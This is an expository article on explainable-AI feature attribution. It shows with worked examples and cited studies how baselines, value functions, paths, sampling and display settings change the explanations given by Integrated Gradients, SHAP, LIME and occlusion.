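# How Implementation Choices Change the Output of Explainability Methods, and the Case for Customisable Explainers

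## Feature attribution and the choices inside it

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. A feature may be a column in a table, a word in a sentence or a patch of an image. People use these numbers to check models for errors and bias, and to justify automated decisions in areas such as credit and medicine. Almost all of these techniques need settings to run, and the settings can change which feature appears to matter most, even when the model and the input stay the same.

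In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) study a flood-detection network that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. To explain a prediction, they overwrite one part of the image at a time and record how the probability of the predicted class changes. A fall means that the network relied on that part, and a rise means that the part was a distraction. For one image, they varied both the shape of the overwritten parts (small separate squares, large overlapping squares, or irregular segments that follow the structure of the image) and the filling (the lowest value in the image channel, a substituted patch, or the same pixels in shuffled order). The resulting heatmaps differ visibly, and over the whole study the settings produced "ambiguous and even contradictory explanations". Calm water looks dark in radar images, so overwriting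 a patch with the lowest value may make it look like water.

An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for one model output. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features, it is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, usually with positive and negative entries. An explainer is the procedure that turns a model and an input into an explanation, including its settings. A setting, often called a hyperparameter, is any value or option that the user or the software must fix. By these definitions, Schlegel and Hänsch ran several explainers, although they would all be classed as one method in a textbook.

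### Five common methods

The gradient is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input, which measures how sharply the output responds to a very small change in feature $i$. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes it as a measure of sensitivity and keeps the word "attribution" for methods that divide up the output itself.

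Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare the method with the plain gradient in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the curve has flattened and the gradient is only 0.034, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.993, the function's full increase from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$.

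SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages how much the output changes when feature $i$ becomes known, across the possible orders of the features. KernelSHAP, its common general-purpose version, fills in the features that are still unknown with values from a set of rows called the background data.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and queries the model on each. It then fits a simple surrogate model, usually a sparse linear one, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the attribution scores. The fit gives more weight to perturbations closer to the input, and the kernel width sets how quickly that weight falls with distance.

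Occlusion overwrites one feature or image patch at a time and scores it by how much the model's output drops. The flood heatmaps come from variants of this method.

### Removal, behaviour and summary

SHAP, LIME and occlusion all measure how a model's output changes when some of its input information is removed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this principle in 26 existing methods and showed that three choices specify each method.

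The first step is feature removal. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the explainer needs a rule, called the value function, that gives the model's output $F(x_S)$ when only the features in a set $S$ are treated as known. The second step is to choose the model behaviour, a number $u(S)$ computed from that output. It can be the prediction itself or the prediction's loss (its error against the true label). With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible sets $S$, too many to read, so a summary technique condenses all the values $u(S)$ into $d$ scores.

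For occlusion, $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$: the explainer sets absent features to zero. The behaviour is the prediction, and the summary removes one feature from the full set $D$:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

KernelSHAP also explains the prediction, but it averages the output over background values for the absent features, $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, and summarises with the Shapley value:

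$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | Prediction | Removes one at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Averages over background data | Prediction | Shapley value |
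| LossSHAP | Averages over values likely given the known features | Loss | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Inserts a default, such as gray | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Draws replacements that depend on the original value | Prediction | Weighted linear fit |

The two LIME rows remove features differently. This scheme does not cover Gradients or Integrated Gradients, but Sarpong and Commey's survey covers both with a wider list of choices. In that list, Integrated Gradients depends on a reference and a path.

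Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, so one can be changed while the others stay fixed. For example, the model $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1.4 for the input $(1, 1, 1)$. Removed features are set to 0. Occlusion gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0, because either one alone keeps the maximum at 1. It gives $x_3$ a score of 0.4, so only $x_3$ appears to matter. If only the summary changes, to the Shapley value, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score 0.5 on average, because each raises the output by 1 when it is added before the other and by nothing otherwise. Feature $x_3$ still scores 0.4 but now ranks last.

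The other two choices can also overturn the result. If the behaviour is the squared error and the true value is 1, occlusion gives $x_3$ a score of −0.16 because this feature moved the prediction past the true value. If instead most rows in the data have $x_3 = 1$ and the explainer replaces the feature's value with that common value, the occlusion score of $x_3$ falls to 0 and no feature appears to matter.

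On real data, some choices change the explanation much more than others. Covert and colleagues trained a model on census records with 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They combined six removal strategies with five summaries to produce 30 explanations for a single person. Five of the 30 relied on models retrained on subsets of the features, so they do not strictly explain the same fixed model. Across 256 people, the summary that differed most from the others was the average output over random feature sets that contain the feature. Replacing absent features with default values or uniform random draws also led to very different explanations. Drawing the absent features jointly rather than independently made almost no difference. Covert and colleagues suggest that the features depend on each other only weakly, or that the model did not learn the dependence,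 so the agreement may not hold for strongly correlated data.

### What more computation can repair

Few explainers compute their scores exactly. The Shapley value needs $u(S)$ for every set of features, which means 8 sets for three features and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore works with a sample. What it returns has two parts:

$$\hat\phi_M = \phi + \varepsilon_M$$

Here $\phi$ is the target quantity, the attribution that the explainer would return with unlimited computation, and $\varepsilon_M$ is the estimation error left after $M$ samples or steps. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 algorithms along this line, by how they remove features and by how they estimate the result. (Covert, Lundberg and Lee use the words "target quantity" differently, for the model behaviour.)

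The baseline, value function, kernel width and summary technique determine what quantity an explainer estimates. The number of sampled orders, the number of integration steps and the random seed affect only the estimation error. When an explainer samples $M$ orders at random, the variance of a Shapley estimate is proportional to $1/M$, so a hundred times as many samples make the typical error ten times smaller.

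In the three-feature example, the estimate for $x_1$ is the share of sampled orders in which $x_1$ comes before $x_2$. With ten orders, its standard error is 0.16, and in about 17% of runs $x_1$ scores 0.3 or less, which ranks it below $x_3$. With a thousand orders, the standard error is 0.016 and this practically never happens. Occlusion needs only four calls to the model and has no sampling error, so more computation would not move its scores of 0, 0 and 0.4 any closer to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Extra computation reduces the noise in an estimate but does not change the target quantity, which the settings determine, so two explainers with different targets converge on different answers.

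The number of integration steps affects the result, as the number of samples does. For the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, integrating the gradient from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ gives 0.993. If software approximates this integral with a sum over equal steps, taking the gradient at the end of each, it gets 0.03 with one step, 0.77 with ten and 0.97 with a hundred.

This suggests a simple test when two explanations conflict, which is to run both again with a much larger computational budget. If the gap closes, it was estimation error; otherwise it comes from the settings, and looking for the one correct explanation may be a mistake. Higgs and colleagues built reference explanations from the known equations of a small chaotic weather-like system, and concluded that families of methods answer different questions rather than approximate one true explanation.

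Some settings can affect either the estimation error or the quantity being estimated, depending on their purpose. If a hundred background rows represent a whole population, using more rows reduces error. But if they are the comparison group the user wants, choosing other rows changes the target. Using values that are likely given the known features is also difficult, because the explainer must estimate their distribution from data. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes the procedures for this as more complex and error-prone. With a fixed dataset and estimation model, extra sampling will not correct a badly estimated distribution.

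Display settings are applied after the scores have been computed. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows the same explanation four times, with the scores divided by either the maximum or the 99th percentile, taken over either that explanation or a whole set. Dividing each heatmap by its own maximum gives every map an equally dark spot, so a faint explanation looks as strong as a pronounced one. More computation would not help, because this effect comes from the scaling and not from errors in the scores. But some routine plotting steps change more than the appearance. The recipe in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes absolute values, sums the three colour channels, caps the largest values at the 99th percentile and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Anyone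 who then ranks pixels by the result is ranking a different quantity from the original scores, because their signs have been discarded and the channels combined.

### Measuring how far two explanations differ

Experiments on settings need a number for the distance between two attributions. The most common is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the features and ignores the size of the scores. Without ties it is

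$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Rank order suits explanations because people tend to read them as rankings, but the measure gives the top of the list no special weight. If two explanations of a five-feature model differ only in that the top two features trade places, $\rho$ is 0.9. With fifty features the same swap leaves it above 0.999, although the answer to "what mattered most?" has changed.

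Keeping or dropping the sign of the scores also changes how features rank. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks features from the largest score to the smallest, which puts a feature with a strongly negative score last. Ranking by absolute value puts it near the top. The Spearman correlation between the scores (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) is 0.5 with signs and 1 without. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reports rank correlations both with and without signs.

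Top-$k$ Jaccard overlap looks only at the head of the list. It takes the $k$ highest-scoring features from each explanation, sets $A$ and $B$, and divides the number they share by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two top-five lists with three features in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The score depends on the chosen list length $k$ but not on the order of features within the lists.

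For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. For windows $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM registers whether high scores form similar shapes in similar places. It can also move when someone merely rescales one of the maps, so a display setting can pass for a difference between explanations.

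All of these comparisons hold the model fixed, but changing the model class also changes explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets on inputs where their predictions agreed. The mean Spearman correlation between their explanations was 0.68 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 for a tree-based model paired with a linear one.

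## The baseline in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a model's output at the input $x$ and its output at a baseline $x'$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They use the baseline to represent the absence of a cause, because when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

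### The formula and its fixed total

The score of feature $i$ is the product of two factors. The first, $x_i - x'_i$, is the feature's change from its baseline value to its input value. The second, the integral, is the output's average sensitivity to that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Every feature changes at a constant rate along this line as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

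By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at a rate of $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate shows that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check the number of steps. The user adds up the scores, compares the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$ and takes more steps if the two differ too much. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$. But the check works equally well for every baseline, so it cannot show whether a baseline is suitable.

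The area of a rectangle, $f = x_1 x_2$, shows how much the baseline can change. At $(4, 3)$ the output is 12. The gradient for $x_1$ is simply $x_2$, and its average along a straight line is the midpoint between start and end, so

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}$$

With the baseline $(2, 0)$, for example, the attribution to $x_1$ is 3, because $x_1$ increases by 2 while $x_2$ averages 1.5. The attribution to $x_2$ is 9, because $x_2$ increases by 3 while $x_1$ averages 3.

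| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The attributions have the same total under all three baselines, but the feature with the largest attribution changes. All three baselines also meet Sundararajan and colleagues' first condition for a good baseline, which is that its output should be close to zero. This lets the user read the attributions as a division of the output among the features. Their second condition is that the baseline should carry no signal. They give the example of a microscope photograph with a tiny, carefully designed alteration, which could have a score of zero for "elephant" but would still leave traces of its content in the attributions. In the rectangle example, this condition favours $(0, 0)$, provided that zero means absence.

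### Zero, mean, blurred and noise baselines

An all-zero baseline treats a feature as absent when its value is 0. For images, this baseline is usually a black picture, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still describes as standard practice. If a pixel in the explained image is also black, then $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and its score is 0, however large the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts get no credit for the correct prediction. Any other constant colour creates the same problem for pixels of that colour.

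The medical example is more worrying. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level were 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance.

A pixel value of zero does not always mean black. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) uses handwritten-digit data whose pixel values run from −0.42 to 2.82 after preprocessing, so a zero is dark gray. In text models, the all-zero vector does not correspond to any word, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it as the baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and the zero vector is the shortest possible.

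A mean baseline compares the input with a typical case instead of with an absence of features. It avoids impossible values such as a blood sugar of 0, but it gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value equals its average. Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean can also be highly atypical, even when it lies close to the data. For example, if patients fall into two groups, one with high values and one with low values, the mean lies in the gap between them and may not resemble any patient.

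A blurred baseline treats absence as loss of detail. The user smooths the image until the object is no longer recognisable, which matches how people think of missing visual information. But a pixel in an even patch of sky hardly changes when blurred, so it gets a score near zero, while edges and fine texture get high scores. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information. The user must also choose how much to blur.

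A random-noise baseline represents an absent pixel with an arbitrary value. Some of these values will happen to be close to those of the original pixels, which then score near 0 whether or not they matter to the prediction. Averaging over several noise baselines reduces this effect. Noise is also no more natural an input than a black image. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, call both outliers compared with the images used to train such models.

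Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a baseline that avoids the colour problem by setting every pixel to the allowed value furthest from its original, so that no pixel can match its baseline. However, the resulting picture contains a great deal of information about the original image, so it no longer represents absence. Tan notes that it even preserves the outlines of objects.

### Baselines defined by the model's output

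The baselines above are uninformative to a person, or typical of a dataset. Tan argues that what matters is whether they are uninformative to the model, and proposes the input at which the predicted class probabilities have the highest entropy:

$$x' = \arg\max_x H(p(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is highest when the model rates all classes as equally likely. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to raise the entropy, finds a single baseline that can be used for all of a model's predictions. Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which the relevant features were known. Among baselines with the same value for every feature, the ones that gave the most accurate scores were close to the entropy peak. Handwritten digits have no known correct scores, so Tan compared the scores for them with a combination of several explainers, which is much weaker evidence.

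Many different inputs can leave a model undecided, and the search returns only one of them. That input may contain patterns that the model responds to strongly but whose effects cancel out across classes. The altered microscope photograph has a similar problem.

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also look for a baseline for which the model favours no class, but they choose a different one for each explained input. For a two-class model, their ideal baseline is the closest point to the explained input that lies within the range of the data and has a probability of 0.5 for each class. Their search starts from a data point and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the class to which the model currently gives the lower probability. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeated searches produce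 a sample of points on the decision boundary, and the user picks the one nearest to the explained input.

In experiments by Morasso and colleagues, the nearest boundary point gave only positive scores, while a distant boundary point gave a mixture of signs. They regard the positive scores as a sign of reliability, partly because a line from a distant point may cross the boundary several times. But geometry alone can produce positive scores. For a model that passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid, the shortest line from the boundary to the input runs parallel to the weights $w$. Each difference $x_i - x'_i$ is then proportional to $w_i$, and each score is proportional to $w_i^2$. No feature can count against the prediction, and the ranking is the same for every input. Such scores may be acceptable for explaining what separates a case from the nearest undecided one, but they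 are poor at explaining what is unusual about the case. Morasso and colleagues tested the guidelines only on synthetic data, the largest set being simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels.

### Scoring the baselines

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three baselines on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the image classifier ResNet-18. Its measure, DiffID, combines two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest and tracks the model's confidence. If the attribution has found the important pixels, confidence drops quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a good attribution makes confidence rise quickly and the area is large. DiffID is the insertion area minus the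 deletion area, so higher is better. If both tests fill in missing pixels the same way, a random order scores about 0.

Changing only the baseline almost doubled the score of Integrated Gradients, from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The mean colour scored 0.272. Morasso and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, with known correct explanations, in which mean baselines also outperformed zero baselines.

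These results are a good reason to doubt the black default for photographs. They are weaker evidence that blurring is best, because the tests have to replace the removed pixels with something. Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified images and did not name a best baseline. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others, and the blurred baseline matched them when the test also removed pixels by blurring. When they instead removed a box around each heatmap's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the picture.

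Goh and colleagues found that noise baselines outperformed black ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. With the classifier DenseNet121, the area under their deletion curve was 23.6 for a black baseline and 21.5 for a single noise baseline, where lower is better. But their deletion test also replaced the removed regions with random noise, which may have favoured the noise baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a simple linear model, the choice of what replaces the removed regions determines which attribution method wins.

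### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is satisfactory, the user can average over a whole distribution of them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this method Expected Gradients:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

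Each sample consists of one baseline from the distribution $D$, usually a random training example, and one random position on the line from that baseline to the input, so it requires only one gradient computation. The scores sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. A black pixel still gets a score of zero from baselines that are black at that position, but it gets a score from the others, so no colour is automatically excluded.

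Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with ordinary Integrated Gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored better on 17, though usually by a small margin. On the first measure, it scored 3.73 and Integrated Gradients scored 3.67, while the plain gradient scored only 0.10.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tested Expected Gradients on a network trained on altered digits, in which the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label. Expected Gradients showed that the network relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector produced a map that looked more sensible to a person, because it traced the digit, but the map gave no information about how the network worked. Choosing the baseline with the best-looking heatmap can therefore favour the wrong explanation.

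Averaging over baselines also has drawbacks. The sum of the scores needs more samples to converge than it does with a single baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background in images.

Erion and colleagues' method replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution of baselines, although they say it eliminates a setting. KernelSHAP users must similarly choose background data. In the rectangle example, an equal mix of the three baselines gives scores of 6.3 and 5.7, and $x_1$ leads. If $(2, 0)$ is twice as common as each of the others, the scores are 5.5 and 6.5, and $x_2$ leads.

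### Changing the path

The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. If the baseline of the rectangle is $(0, 0)$ and $x_1$ grows to 4 before $x_2$ grows to 3, the area stays at 0 while $x_1$ grows, so $x_2$ gets all 12 points. If $x_2$ grows first, $x_1$ gets all 12 points, and both paths satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line from baseline to input because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features the same score. Two features are interchangeable here if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Averaging over all the paths that change one feature at a time, as Shapley methods do, also has this property but can give different scores. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with an input of $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zeros, the straight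 line gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the average splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

Most newer paths are designed to avoid noisy gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that a straight line from an all-zero baseline begins outside the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients, from Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), changes the least important pixels first instead of changing all pixels together. Spectral Integrated Gradients, from Kim and colleagues, breaks the difference between baseline and input into components and adds the largest first, which in photographs usually means broad shapes before fine detail.

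Their baseline comparison included all three methods, with these DiffID scores:

| Path | All-zero | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each path has a different best baseline. The all-zero image is the worst choice for the straight line and the best for the spectral path, so advice about baselines does not carry over from one path to another. The spectral path's lead over the straight line also depends heavily on the baseline, falling from 0.189 with an all-zero image to 0.010 with a blurred one. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path may therefore come from compensating for a bad baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes a fixed baseline and that the mathematical argument for their path does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

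### A defect or a question?

Goh and colleagues suggest that the need for a baseline may be a "fundamental flaw" of Integrated Gradients. A good baseline would have to suit every input and stay close to the data, and such a point may not exist. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, averages over random points around the input and needs no fixed baseline. But they say the user must select its noise scale carefully, so the method still depends on a choice of comparison points.

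Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, take the opposite view, comparing an attribution without a baseline to the speed of a car without anything stationary to measure it against. Sarpong and Commey likewise consider dependence on the baseline mathematically necessary, since the method divides up $f(x) - f(x')$, which is undefined without a choice of $x'$. The issue also applies to methods without a baseline setting. Higgs and colleagues class the product of gradient and feature value as an attribution with an implicit baseline, fixed by the method.

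A medical example supports this second view. Suppose a linear model lowers a patient's dementia risk score by 2 points for every cubic centimetre of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A patient has 3 cubic centimetres and the healthy average is 4. With a baseline of zero, the hippocampus gets an attribution of −6 and seems to protect the patient. With the healthy average as the baseline, its attribution is +2, so it raises the risk. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who asks why this patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's needs the second.

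Users can also define the baseline by the output it should produce. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, start at the input and gradually change it until the model's class probabilities are close to uniform. They note that the target could instead be a tie between two classes or a prediction that favours a particular alternative. These targets would suit someone who wants to know why the model chose one diagnosis over another.

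If the baseline is treated as a question, we still have to choose which question to ask about a photograph. Cui and Fan defend the all-zero image, although they show that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black picture. They argue that working backwards from a neutral output to an input is almost impossible for a deep network. This is too pessimistic given the searches by Tan and by Morasso and colleagues, although those searches do not find a unique answer. The all-zero baseline also compares the photograph with a black image, and few people who ask why a model recognised a whale want that comparison.

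The two views can both be right about different cases. When a user changes the baseline from the average healthy patient to the average patient in intensive care, the scores should change, because the comparison has changed. When a user replaces one random noise image with another, the comparison hasn't changed in any way that matters to them, so a different leading feature is a defect. Scores that come mainly from erratic gradients on a part of the path far from real data are also defective. A user can justify the first kind of change if they chose the baseline for a reason, but not if they accepted a software default without considering it.

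## How Shapley methods treat absent features

Integrated Gradients evaluates the model's gradients along one line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value instead requires an output for every combination of known and unknown features, and the value function supplies these outputs. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of this function as often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation.

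### The formula and the function it needs

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of the $d$ players earns together. If the players arrive one at a time, each receives the average change in earnings that their arrival causes:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all $d!$ orders of the features, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features already present when feature $i$ is added. Grouping the orders by this set turns the average into KernelSHAP's weighted sum over feature sets.

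Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms for every $v$ with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The shares add up to the full earnings (efficiency). Two players with the same effect on every group get the same share (symmetry). A player who never changes the earnings gets nothing (dummy). If the earnings of two ventures are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two (linearity). The proof starts with a venture that earns 1 if everyone in some group $T$ takes part and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and efficiency then give each member $1/|T|$. Every $v$ is a weighted sum of such ventures, so linearity determines the shares for every $v$.

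In a Shapley explanation of a model, the features are the players, and their scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. A cooperative game defines a value for every subset of players, but a model $f$ has no output for "income known, age unknown". The user therefore has to construct the value function $v$ from $f$ before applying the Shapley formula, usually by keeping the known features at their actual values and replacing the unknown ones.

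### Three value functions

The single-baseline version takes the absent features from one reference input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal version, also known as interventional, takes them from the background data, one row after another, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Its scores equal the average of the single-baseline scores over all the background rows. The conditional or observational version averages only over cases that match the input on the known features:

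$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose a model predicts insurance claims, and a Shapley method treats a person's age as absent but keeps the fact that they hold a driving licence. The marginal version combines the licence with every age in the data, including ages below the legal driving age, while the conditional version uses only the ages of licence holders.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, typically return marginal scores. TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" option that estimates conditional averages from the training rows in each branch of a tree. When features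 are correlated, the marginal and path-dependent options give different scores for the same tree.

When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to show what happens when they are not. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input $(1, 1)$ the value functions are:

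| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version still draws $x_1$ from the whole background, where it averages 0.5. The conditional version infers from $x_2 = 1$ that $x_1$ must also be 1. With two features there are two orders to average, so the marginal scores are

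$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14$$

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model does not use. A single baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives scores of $(1, 0)$, and a baseline of $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$. The marginal version gives the average of these two scores, $(0.5, 0)$.

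### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Shapley's theorem proves that only one way of dividing a given value function $v$ among the features satisfies the four axioms, but it doesn't specify how to obtain $v$ from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore reject the inference that the theorem singles out one correct explanation, although this apparent uniqueness is part of SHAP's appeal. In the example above, $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ each satisfy all four axioms for their own value function.

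The second answer satisfies the dummy axiom even though the model ignores $x_2$, because the axiom concerns $v$, and the conditional $v$ rises from 0.5 to 1 when $x_2$ becomes known. Readers of an explanation, however, care about $f$ and expect a feature that $f$ ignores to score zero. When Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms for $f$, the conditional version breaks several of them. Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features. The conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven, whereas the single-baseline version gave all seven a score of zero.

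Their example of a failure of linearity is less convincing. It has two correlated features and the models $f_1 = y^2$ and $f_2 = x$. Feature $y$ scores 22.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, but 13.25 for their sum. Sundararajan and Najmi get the first two scores by listing only the feature that each model uses. Listing both features every time gives $y$ scores of 11.25 and 2, which do add up to 13.25. The example therefore shows that conditional scores depend on which unused features the user includes.

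Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem of their own, with axioms about the model. The single-baseline version is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, indifference to units of measurement, and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score never falls either. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the feature values, while the single-baseline Shapley version divides it into 170 and 46. The user therefore still has to choose between axioms, and both theorems apply only once a baseline has been chosen.

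### Explaining the model or the data

The strongest theoretical argument for the marginal version comes from Janzing and colleagues. They regard the model as a causal system whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of an input, one sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. In the notation of causal inference, this intervention is written with the do-operator:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

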